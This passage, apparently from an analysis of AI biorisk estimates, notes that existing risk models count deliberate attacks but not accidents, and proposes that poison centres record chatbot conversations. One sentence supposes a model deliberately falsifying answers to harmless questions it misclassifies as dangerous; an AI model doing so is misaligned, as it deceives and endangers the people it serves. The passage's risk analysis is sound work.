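Biology is the clearest example of that exception. Righetti lists accidental release separately from deliberate misuse and mentions the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, but his estimate covers only deliberate attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's phrase "human-caused epidemic" could include accidents, but its headline figures don't separate them from attacks. Murray and colleagues count the damage from successful cyberattacks, which leaves out any damage a failed one might do to the systems it touches.

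People at risk of an accident may also far outnumber attackers. Those at risk include people who try a dangerous procedure out of curiosity and, if a model deliberately falsifies its answers, people whose harmless questions the model misclassified as dangerous.

None of the three risk models estimates how often this happens. Poison centres and emergency departments could help by asking patients whether they had followed a chatbot's instructions and, if the patient agrees, keeping a copy of the chatbot conversation. Specialists could then check whether the instructions were wrong or the patient had followed them incorrectly.
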